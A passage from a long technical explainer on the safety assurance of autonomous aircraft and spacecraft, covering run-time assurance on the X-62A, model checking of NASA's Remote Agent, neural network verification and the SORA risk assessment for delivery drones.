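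In testing that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an Air Force Research Laboratory paper from 2019 or later, reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in service since September 2014. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, which account for 75% of F-16 deaths. The rescues are stronger evidence than the estimate because the pilots were in real danger and the system used one simple manoeuvre to save them.

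### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 on which the US Air Force tests experimental controllers, including AI agents. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The Air Force proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when AI agents began flying the jet in December 2022. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force's test pilot school, told The Air Current that the agents were "completely unproven robots" but that every flight was considered low risk, no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

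That arrangement let the developers work quickly. They changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. In September 2023 the AI-flown jet fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes. The jets came within 2,000 ft (610 m) of each other at 1,200 mph during these passes. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from meeting, which leaves a safety pilot little time to correct a mistake.

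A year later, the X-62A tested a more gradual kind of protection, with a human pilot in place of the AI. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, mixed the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees:

**command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command**

The software simulates the backup turn from the jet's current state and measures how close the jet would come to a limit. λ (lambda) is nearly 0 far from any limit, and the pilot flies normally. It reaches 1 at the edge of the safe region, where the backup has full control.

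In five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, the pilot tried to break the limits. The jet stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 ft and 22,700 ft when the pilot tried to fly through each in turn. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, which also included geofences. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

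In the g-limit test, the software kept its own command between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured force exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. The safety proof relies on a simplified model in which the jet can't overshoot this way. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind. The overshoots were harmless, but a limit set exactly where danger begins would leave no margin for them.

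AI agents flew the X-62A again in tests announced in August 2026. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that they made 27 intercepts in eight flights, using an infrared sensor to find other aircraft. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) says the jet follows AI commands within limits set by its users. In July, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, under human supervision.

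The number of intercepts measures what the agents can do, but judging the safety system would require knowing how often it stepped in and how often it needed to. The X-62A's record also transfers poorly to drones, because a pilot on board takes over when its safety system trips, while a drone's backup has to keep the aircraft safe on its own.

### Near another spacecraft

Spacecraft that dock with or inspect one another need a different backup, because stopping is not always safe in orbit. A spacecraft that stops directly ahead of or behind its target, on the same orbit, stays there, but one that stops above or below the target drifts. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative, an elliptical path around the target that requires no thrust and is twice as long in the direction of travel as it is high. In the simplified equations that engineers use for such orbits, a spacecraft on this path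 keeps its distance even if its engine fails.

In the paper's simulated example, a 50 kg spacecraft has to stay at least 500 m from its target. Its thrusters produce 0.5 N in each direction, enough to change its speed by 1 cm/s every second. From 1 m/s it needs 100 seconds and 50 m to stop, so its speed limit falls as it gets closer. At each step the monitor checks that the spacecraft could still reach one of the safe loops after carrying out the next command. If it couldn't, the backup takes over.

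People still do much of this work. *Architecting Autonomy for Safe Microgravity Free-Flyer Inspection* (2026) gives the example of cargo deliveries to the International Space Station, where a 200 m keep-out sphere limits autonomous operation. It also advises caution because some of the few inspection craft launched so far, such as Seeker, had failures in orbit. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a US project that combines neural-network control with run-time assurance, but for a hypothetical inspection mission. Some teams test the software on small drones instead of satellites, so it runs on moving hardware but not in orbital motion.

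### When the monitor cannot help

A monitor works from a state estimate, so sensor failures can defeat it. If the position error in the geofence example were 10 m instead of 3 m, the drone could end up 7 m inside the playground. A failed navigation unit could have worse effects on Auto GCAS, causing it to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore made it stay off whenever a system it depends on has failed, although this leaves the pilot without its protection.

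Two safety rules can also conflict. Suppose the fence requires the drone to brake at 2 m/s² or more, but another drone is following so closely that braking harder than 1 m/s² would cause a collision. No command satisfies both rules, even though each filter is correct. F3269 requires an arbitrator, a function that chooses between conflicting monitors, but somebody has to decide which monitors take priority.

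Hobbs and colleagues compare two ways to handle such conflicts. In a modular design, each rule has its own monitor, and the system deals with the most urgent danger first. Engineers can verify and replace the parts separately, but the aircraft may cross a geofence while avoiding the ground. An integrated design looks for a manoeuvre that respects both rules, but takes much more money and time. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses an integrated design and tests it in simulation, with a neural network flying a model of the X-62A. Sometimes no manoeuvre respects both rules, so the order of priority matters in either design. An aircraft maker would probably rank avoiding the ground above staying inside the geofence, while the warehouse crew would give priority to the fence around the playground.

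Sometimes no backup is safe. A fixed-wing drone can't brake to a hover, so it has to turn away, and the radius of its turn is:

**radius = speed² ÷ (9.8 × tan(bank angle))**

At 20 m/s and a bank of 45 degrees, the drone's turn radius is about 41 m, so it needs 82 m of width to turn round. It can't turn safely at that speed and bank in a 60 m corridor between two fences, so the monitor has to stop it from entering. The monitor can't do this when the mission requires the vehicle to enter a state with no safe escape. A Mars lander that has released its parachute can't go back, and Auto GCAS must not act during a landing, when the pilot intends to touch down. Run-time assurance can still enforce some limits in these phases, such as a maximum tilt, but it can't guarantee that the vehicle has a safe escape.

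A vehicle can also stay safe without ever finishing its mission. F3269 includes the case where the backup keeps the vehicle within its limits but never hands control back. Suppose the crew sets a waypoint 6 m from the fence, with an acceptance radius of 2 m, and the filter always subtracts 9 m from the measured distance. The drone will stop 9 m from the fence, which is 3 m short of the waypoint and outside the radius. The controller will keep commanding it forward, and the filter will keep blocking the command, until the battery runs low and the return-home rule takes over.

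The filter has worked correctly, but its margin is too large for a slow drone. At 1 m/s the drone needs only about 3.6 m to stop, including the delay and position error, so a margin that shrank with speed would let it reach the waypoint. If the waypoint were beyond the fence, changing the margin would not help, and the monitor would have to report the blocked command to the planner, which could then skip that picture and continue the survey.

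## Tests, proofs and approval before flight

A run-time monitor reacts only when a vehicle approaches one of its limits. It would probably have done nothing when Remote Agent stalled in 1999, because the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. Engineers have to find errors of that kind before flight, by testing the software or proving that it has certain properties. Somebody then has to decide whether the results are good enough to approve the flight.

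### How the team tested Remote Agent

JPL can run a fixed list of Perseverance's commands through a digital twin before sending them. Remote Agent wrote its own commands in flight, so its team could test only a sample of the situations it might meet. The team started from two planned missions, one of 12 hours and one of six days, and varied the goals, the timing of faults and the spacecraft's responses. They spread these tests over several machines, as Nayak and colleagues describe.

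| Machines | Realism | Speed | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three computers with the team's own simulators | Low | Real time to 7 times faster | About 200 variations of the planner's goals and starting state, hundreds of likely failures, 20 scenarios for the whole system |
| One flight-type computer with the project's official simulators | Medium | Real time | Six scenarios with faults |
| Two computers connected to spare flight hardware | High | Real time | Normal scenarios, timing and a few safety requirements |

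The realistic machines were scarce, and on one of them the team could run only ten tests in four weeks. The full set of tests for the cheap machines took about a week, partly because Remote Agent could skip idle time. It also helped that a tool ran the tests overnight, though people still had to review the results.

The team found and fixed over 800 bugs on the cheap machines in six months. The six medium-realism scenarios then revealed none. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, gives a much lower count of 100 to 200 bugs over 18 months. The two papers' counts may cover different things, since developers fixed many bugs without reporting them formally.

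For the planner, the team chose tests so that every pair of values appeared together at least once. For example, three quantities with ten possible values each make 1,000 combinations, but 100 well-chosen tests can include every pair. Those tests include only a tenth of the three-way combinations, though, and one of the planner's problems depended on three quantities at once: the engine's start-up time, the wait until the next round of pictures, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid.

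That problem and others came to light in early 1999, outside the formal tests. In most of these cases, the planner was working correctly but ran out of time before it found a plan. The testers had assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. Shortening the mission from six days to two had also removed the spare time between activities, so the planner had to backtrack more.

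It was too late to extend the whole test set, so the team concentrated on when the planner might have to restart after a failure. They identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. The tests revealed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times. The team wrote a procedure for that case instead of changing the software again.

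By then the team was reluctant to change the software. From January 1999 a board of senior members voted on every proposed fix, line by line. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Each fix altered software that had already passed several rounds of tests, and there was no time to repeat them all on the realistic machines. The board often preferred to fly with a known bug and plan the mission so that it would not matter, because a hurried fix could introduce a new bug that would be harder to avoid.

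### What 300 clean hours can show

Remote Agent also ran for more than 300 hours on JPL's flight testbed without the deadlock that stopped it after about 20 hours in flight. Those 300 hours are weaker evidence than they seem to be that the deadlock was rare, so the early failure in flight may not have been very bad luck.

Suppose the software fails at random at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per hour. The chance that it survives 300 hours is e^(−300λ). Engineers often look for the rate at which so long a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

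**e^(−300λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 0.01 per hour**

This is the 95% upper bound. The true rate may be much lower, but the test gives little reason to rule out rates up to 0.01. At that rate, the chance of a failure during a 24-hour mission is:

**1 − e^(−24 × 0.01) ≈ 0.21**

A perfect record over 300 hours is therefore compatible with a one-in-five chance of failure on the first day.

| Hours without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of failure in 24 hours at that rate |
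|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 hours | 21% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 2.4% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 0.24% |

The last row would take one machine almost three and a half years. Showing a rate below one in a million hours this way would take three million clean hours, or about 340 years for one machine. A team could run many machines at once, but a change to the software would, strictly speaking, reset the count to zero.

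The calculation also assumes that the tests match the flight. Remote Agent's tests did not, because the deadlock depended on the exact order in which parts of the program ran, and the testers had not anticipated the conditions that produced it in flight. More hours on the same testbed might never have reproduced those conditions.

### Searching every order of events

Remote Agent's executive ran many threads at once, and the test team did not control when the computer switched between them. The steps of two ten-step threads can interleave in 184,756 ways. Pecheur points out in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that a successful test therefore doesn't even guarantee that the same test will succeed next time.

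Model checking handles this problem by searching every reachable state of a software model for violations of a stated property. The checker starts from the initial states, follows every possible next step, and records the states it has visited to avoid searching them again. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there. If it finishes without finding one, the model satisfies the property. If it runs out of memory or time first, it can't establish whether the property holds.

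In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, a NASA group applied a model checker called SPIN to the core of the executive. This part of the software kept a table of conditions that tasks depended on. A task that needed the camera on would lock that condition so that no other task could switch the camera off. If the camera went off anyway, a monitoring thread had to notice and stop the tasks that depended on it. In temporal logic, the requirement was:

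**G (condition broken → F tasks informed)**

SPIN found a way to break it:

1. The monitoring thread compares the table with the state of the spacecraft and finds no conflict.
2. It looks at a counter that goes up with every new event. The counter hasn't changed, so the thread decides to sleep until the next event.
3. Before it falls asleep, the camera fails. The counter goes up and the software sends out a wake-up signal, which has no effect on a thread that is still awake.
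4. The thread goes to sleep. The camera is off, and the tasks that need it carry on.

The danger lies in the gap between the second and fourth steps, which might last a few millionths of a second. The group suggested using a critical section so that nothing could happen between the check and the sleep.

The group found five errors with SPIN. Three broke the requirement above, one let a task end without releasing its locks, and one only made the software do some work twice. The programmers said that testing would probably not have found them. The search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and took at most 20 seconds. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, because people had to translate 3,000 lines of the original program into 500 lines that SPIN could read.

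The 1999 deadlock began the same way as the missed event in the 1997 example. One thread checked a counter, found no change and went to sleep just after a new event had arrived. In the 1997 example the next event would have woken the thread, but in flight the only thread that could have produced that event was waiting for a signal from the sleeping one, so both waited indefinitely.

The 1997 study could not have found this second error, because programmers wrote that part of the code after the study ended. The group was also evaluating the method and had neither the assignment nor the people to check all of Remote Agent. Searching all new code for the pattern SPIN had already exposed, a check followed by an unprotected wait, would have taken less work and might have been enough.

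After the flight, the same group tried to find the deadlock over a weekend without being told where it was. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, others built a model of them, and the checker found the deadlock in that model. Havelund's group calls this a "clean room" experiment, but its members knew that an error existed and that it involved communication between the planner and the executive. Several also recognised the pattern from 1997. The experiment shows that a model checker can confirm a suspicion quickly, but the 1997 result is better evidence that it can find errors nobody suspects.

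### What a model leaves out

Both models were abstractions that left out details of the real program to keep the search manageable. Adding ten yes-or-no variables to a program can multiply its number of states by 1,024, so a checker can rarely search the complete code of a large system.

An abstract model can omit errors that exist in the real code. The 1997 model included only a few tasks, and a model with two tasks can't reveal a conflict that needs three. The group did not try to prove formally that its simplifications preserved every error, but every error it found in the model was also in the real code.

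An abstraction can also introduce an error that the real program doesn't have. The model built after the flight used an event counter that went from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0. If three events arrived between two checks, the counter would return to its old value, and the checker could report a missed event. The real program would have detected the event because its counter kept rising. Havelund and colleagues later built a tool that replaced the counter with simple comparisons, such as whether two counts were equal, and automatically worked out how each step of the program affected those comparisons.

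### Checking a drone's decisions

The same methods can check whether a drone's software obeys the rules that pilots follow. Webster, Fisher and colleagues applied them to three British rules of the air in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Two aircraft that meet head-on must each turn right, an aircraft near an airfield must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise, and no aircraft may taxi without permission. The first two rules can conflict, which makes them a useful test.

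A simple model of the drone's decision software obeyed all three rules. When the researchers gave the drone a sensor that noticed only 95% of aircraft approaching head-on, the drone obeyed the first rule on about 87% of the model's possible flights. The figure is below 95% presumably because one flight can include several encounters. With three encounters, the chance of noticing every aircraft is 0.95³, or about 86%. A regulator who knew only the sensor's accuracy would therefore overestimate how often flights comply with the rule.

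They also wrote a more elaborate version as a belief-desire-intention agent with 36 plans, and planted an error in it. The drone should have prioritized avoiding a collision over navigation, but the faulty version gave neither priority, so the drone turned right to avoid the other aircraft and then left to follow its route. The model checker found the fault. Checking this version took minutes or hours, compared with milliseconds for the simple models.

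The rules for the agent concern its beliefs. If it believes that an aircraft is approaching, it must also believe that it is turning right. If its sensor misses the aircraft, the agent has no such belief, so it satisfies the rule even as it flies into a collision. A proof, like a run-time monitor, can therefore fail to ensure safety when the state estimate is wrong.

The formula can also be wrong. In the paper, the agent's version of the taxi rule contains an extra "not", so the rule forbids the agent to taxi if it believes it has permission. This is probably a misprint, but a model checker would check the formula as written. Another problem is that a good pilot sometimes breaks the rules. If the other aircraft is already rolling to its left, turning right, as the rules require, makes a collision more likely. When the researchers changed the agent to turn left in that case, they had to change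 the formula too, because the agent no longer met the original one.

A later study looked at software that NASA had already built. ICAROUS is a prototype for autonomous drones in which separate modules avoid traffic, respect geofences and follow the route. Part of it switches between handlers for take-off, the flight plan and landing, and the flight-plan handler was misbehaving. Humphrey and Muñoz, in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, modelled it in SPIN and worked through three problems, each of which appeared once they had corrected the one before:

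- After take-off, nothing recorded that the drone was now in flight, so the flight plan never started and the software went round in circles.
- The handler then sent the same flight plan over and over again.
- When the landing handler took over, it cut off the flight-plan handler before that handler had run its closing steps.

The fourth version of the model met every requirement set for it. It included only three components, with no other aircraft, no geofences and no exact positions, and its flight plan always had six waypoints. The result therefore concerns how the drone moves from one phase of flight to the next. NASA has separately verified the algorithms for avoiding traffic and respecting geofences, but these two sets of proofs don't show that the modules work correctly together.

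### Components that learn

Neural networks are harder to check because they have no readable rules to translate. Software can still prove some things about them by calculating with ranges. If one unit in a network computes 2a − b, where a lies between 3 and 4 and b between 1 and 2, the result must lie between 4 and 7, so it is always positive. A verifier carries such ranges through the whole network, but they tend to widen at every layer until they are too wide to prove anything, and more exact methods take much longer.

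In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a more exact method on networks designed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved that the networks had several properties, found a case in which one network violated another property, and ran out of time on some of the checks. Each network had only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. A camera picture supplies millions of inputs, and nobody can write "there is a child on the landing pad" as a range of pixel values. Researchers can prove how a network responds to small changes in one picture, but that proof doesn't cover a new scene.

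Two projects from 2026, Takubo and D'Amico's spacecraft guidance system and Singletary and colleagues' flights on the X-62A, offer guarantees only for the optimiser and the safety filter that enforce the software's limits. Neither project proved that the software makes good decisions within those limits.

If software keeps learning in flight, any proof made beforehand applies to an earlier version. Around 2000, Pecheur suggested that the vehicle could check each change before adopting it, but noted that the check would have to fit within tight limits on time and memory. The alternative is to stop the software from learning after its last test, which is simpler but loses some of the benefit of using software that learns.

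### Who has to accept the risk

No test or proof can remove all doubt, so someone has to accept the remaining risk. For a space probe, that is mostly the mission's owner. NASA did not hold Remote Agent, an experiment, to the testing standards for ordinary flight software. The Deep Space 1 project could accept a planner that failed at 0.5% of start times because the project would bear the loss itself.

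The project could also switch Remote Agent off with a single command, so the team had fewer dangers to rule out. Remote Agent could still have used up memory, processor time or radio capacity, so the team tested this with a script that deliberately consumed these resources. It could also have issued a harmful command, so engineers responsible for each part of the spacecraft reviewed the commands from normal scenarios, and software checked them against the flight rules.

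The project weighed two risks to its own spacecraft when it refused the patch for the deadlock but accepted a new six-hour mission. There had been one deadlock in roughly 320 hours, so the chance of another within six hours was about 2%. Nobody could estimate the chance that an almost untested patch would cause something worse.

A delivery drone mainly endangers people who have no part in the mission. They haven't agreed to the risk and can't judge the software, so a public authority decides for them whether the drone may fly. Space missions pose a similar risk to the public during launch and return to Earth, but a probe travelling between planets poses no such risk.

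### One delivery through the SORA method

In the EU, low-risk drone flights need no permission in advance, while the riskiest need certification much like that of a crewed aircraft. For many of the flights in between, operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the method and released the current version, 2.5, in May 2024. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) no longer lowers an operator's risk score for having an emergency response plan.

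The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots keep their own aircraft apart, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control does. These targets are meant to make drones no more dangerous than crewed aviation to people not involved in the flight.

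Take a delivery drone like Amazon's MK30. According to FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025), the MK30 weighs up to 83.2 lb (38 kg) at take-off, cruises at about 50 m and drops its parcel from 4 m. Suppose our drone is no more than 3 m across, can't exceed 35 m/s and flies over a suburb with slightly under 5,000 people per square kilometre. The operator begins with the ground risk class, part of which looks like this:

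| Highest population density (people per km²) | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area, no outsiders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Our flight scores 6. The most densely populated part of the route determines the score, even if the rest is farmland, so a detour around one crowded street can lower it. The area assessed includes the planned route, a margin for abnormal situations and a buffer where the drone should come down if it loses control.

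The operator can then earn points for measures that protect people on the ground. Each point stands for roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. A parachute can earn one point, or two if the evidence for it is very strong. Sheltering, meaning that most people below are inside buildings the drone wouldn't break through, can also earn one or two.

The credit depends on both the equipment and the evidence that it works. Even an excellent parachute has low overall robustness, and earns no credit, if the operator only declares that it works. For medium robustness, the operator normally has to supply evidence, and for high robustness, the authority or a body it appoints has to verify that evidence.

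The operator then rates how likely the drone is to meet a crewed aircraft, on a scale from a to d. Suppose the rating is b, meaning an encounter is unlikely but possible. The two risks together determine the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level), which runs from I to VI.

| Air risk | Final ground risk class 2 or less | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Class 6 | Class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
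| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The SAIL has a large effect on what the drone's designer has to do:

| Credit claimed | Ground risk class | SAIL | Proof of a sound design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | V | Type certificate from EASA |
| Parachute, 1 point | 5 | IV | Design verification report from EASA |
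| Parachute and sheltering, 1 point each | 4 | III | The national authority may accept the designer's own statement |

Two points of credit thus replace a full certificate with a statement from the company that designed the drone. Operators have a strong incentive to claim the second point, but it isn't clear that a 38 kg drone should get it, since it might well go through a roof. If the air risk were c instead of b, the SAIL would stay at IV even with the second point.

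The operator also has to show that the drone won't escape into the surrounding area, which extends as far as it could fly in three minutes, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. For a drone that flies at 35 m/s, that is 6.3 km. The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives on matters such as design, maintenance, training and human error.

SORA doesn't cover privacy, damage to infrastructure or, for now, collisions between drones. It also excludes weapons, which go through military reviews. For drone displays, EASA advises operators to look for failures with a shared cause. Such a failure seems to have brought down 89 drones at Vivid Sydney.

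### What the target demands

A rough calculation connects the death target to the drone's reliability. EASA's *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts*, a 2023 proposal, gives a drone of up to 3 m a critical area of 80 m², which is roughly the ground on which its crash could kill. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, 80 m² contains 0.4 people on average. If everyone is outdoors and the crash kills anyone in that area, the highest acceptable rate of losing control is:

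**0.000001 deaths per hour ÷ 0.4 deaths per crash = 1 loss of control in 400,000 hours**

With two credits worth a factor of ten each, the limit becomes one loss of control in 4,000 hours. The operator would need to fly 12,000 hours without losing control to show this with 95% confidence by testing alone. The FAA's document on Amazon's range in Oregon allows for up to 48 test flights a day on about 250 days a year. If each flight lasted 15 minutes, the testing would take four years with the credits and 400 years without them.

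Authorities must therefore rely largely on other evidence, such as tests of individual parts, design standards, inspections and training. These are reasonable grounds for approval, but they are indirect, so somebody has to argue that together they support the conclusion.

### A safety case and its weakest step

That argument is the safety case. The last step of SORA asks for a "comprehensive safety portfolio" of claims, arguments and evidence. For our delivery drone, the central part might look like this, with invented figures:

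| Claim | Evidence | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| The drone loses control less than once in 4,000 hours | Flight tests, component tests, maintenance records | Deliveries are like the tests |
| After a loss of control, the parachute prevents nine deaths out of ten | 100 test openings without a failure | The parachute also opens in the failures that really happen |
| Being indoors protects nine people out of ten | Population maps, times of flights | The drone doesn't break through roofs |
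| Together, these keep deaths below one per million hours | The calculation above | The claims don't fail for the same reason |

The parachute opened in all 100 tests, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3%, well within the 10% that the claim allows. But a person commanded it to open each time, so the tests did not show whether the software can recognise that the drone is out of control, as it must on a delivery.

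The two MK30s that crashed in Oregon in 2024 stopped their propellers in mid-air because their software had the wrong altitude. Suppose our drone's parachute uses the same altitude estimate, and stays closed when the estimate puts the drone on the ground so that it doesn't open in someone's face after landing. If the estimate wrongly put the drone on the ground in mid-air, theDRONE would fall with its parachute packed. The 100 tests would still be accurate, but they wouldn't cover this failure.

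If a fifth of all losses of control also disabled the trigger, the parachute would fail in about 22% of them, because it would never open in 20% and would fail in 3% of the rest. The risk would fall by a factor of 4.5 instead of ten, and the drone would no longer qualify for its point. A separate trigger that senses free fall with its own accelerometer would largely solve the problem. The operator could test it by shutting down the propellers without sending the parachute system a signal.

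This weakness is in the inference from "the parachute opens when commanded" to "the parachute opens when needed". A reviewer who checks each document separately could easily miss it, because every document would be correct. A good safety case states such inferences explicitly so that people can challenge them.

### The rules in Europe and the United States

EASA (2025) adopted SORA 2.5 on 15 September 2025 and left version 2.0 in force, so national authorities have managed the change themselves. Civil Aviation Authority Norway, for example, accepted new applications under version 2.0 until 31 March 2026, according to its *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025). Its permits last two years, so some drones there may fly under the older method until 2028. Britain has its own version, UK SORA, which took effect on 23 April 2025, according to sUAS News' *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM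 and RPC AMC/GM* (2025).

The United States has had no equivalent general route for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Its rule for small drones, Part 107, covers aircraft of up to 55 lb (25 kg) that the pilot can see. Operators who want to fly beyond that range need a waiver or an exemption. Some delivery companies hold air carrier certificates instead. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) reports seven such operators.

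In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108. AIN (2026) reports that it would let drones of up to 1,320 lb (599 kg) fly routinely beyond the pilot's sight below 400 ft (122 m) without waivers. Operators would still need approval for the area in which they fly, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains, and those with larger fleets or more complex flights would need a certificate and a training programme.

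The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that a presidential order had set for the final Part 108 rule. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over right of way, because the proposal would change which aircraft has to yield when a drone and a crewed aircraft meet at low altitude. In January, the FAA reopened comments on that question and on how drones detect other aircraft. Harrison (2026) reports that the FAA sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations on 10 July. CSIS's later *Beyond Line of Sight* describes the rule as still under review.

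The text was not public when the FAA submitted it. Webster and colleagues turned rules like right of way into formulas, but developers can't finish the formula for an encounter between a drone and a crewed aircraft until they know which one has to turn.
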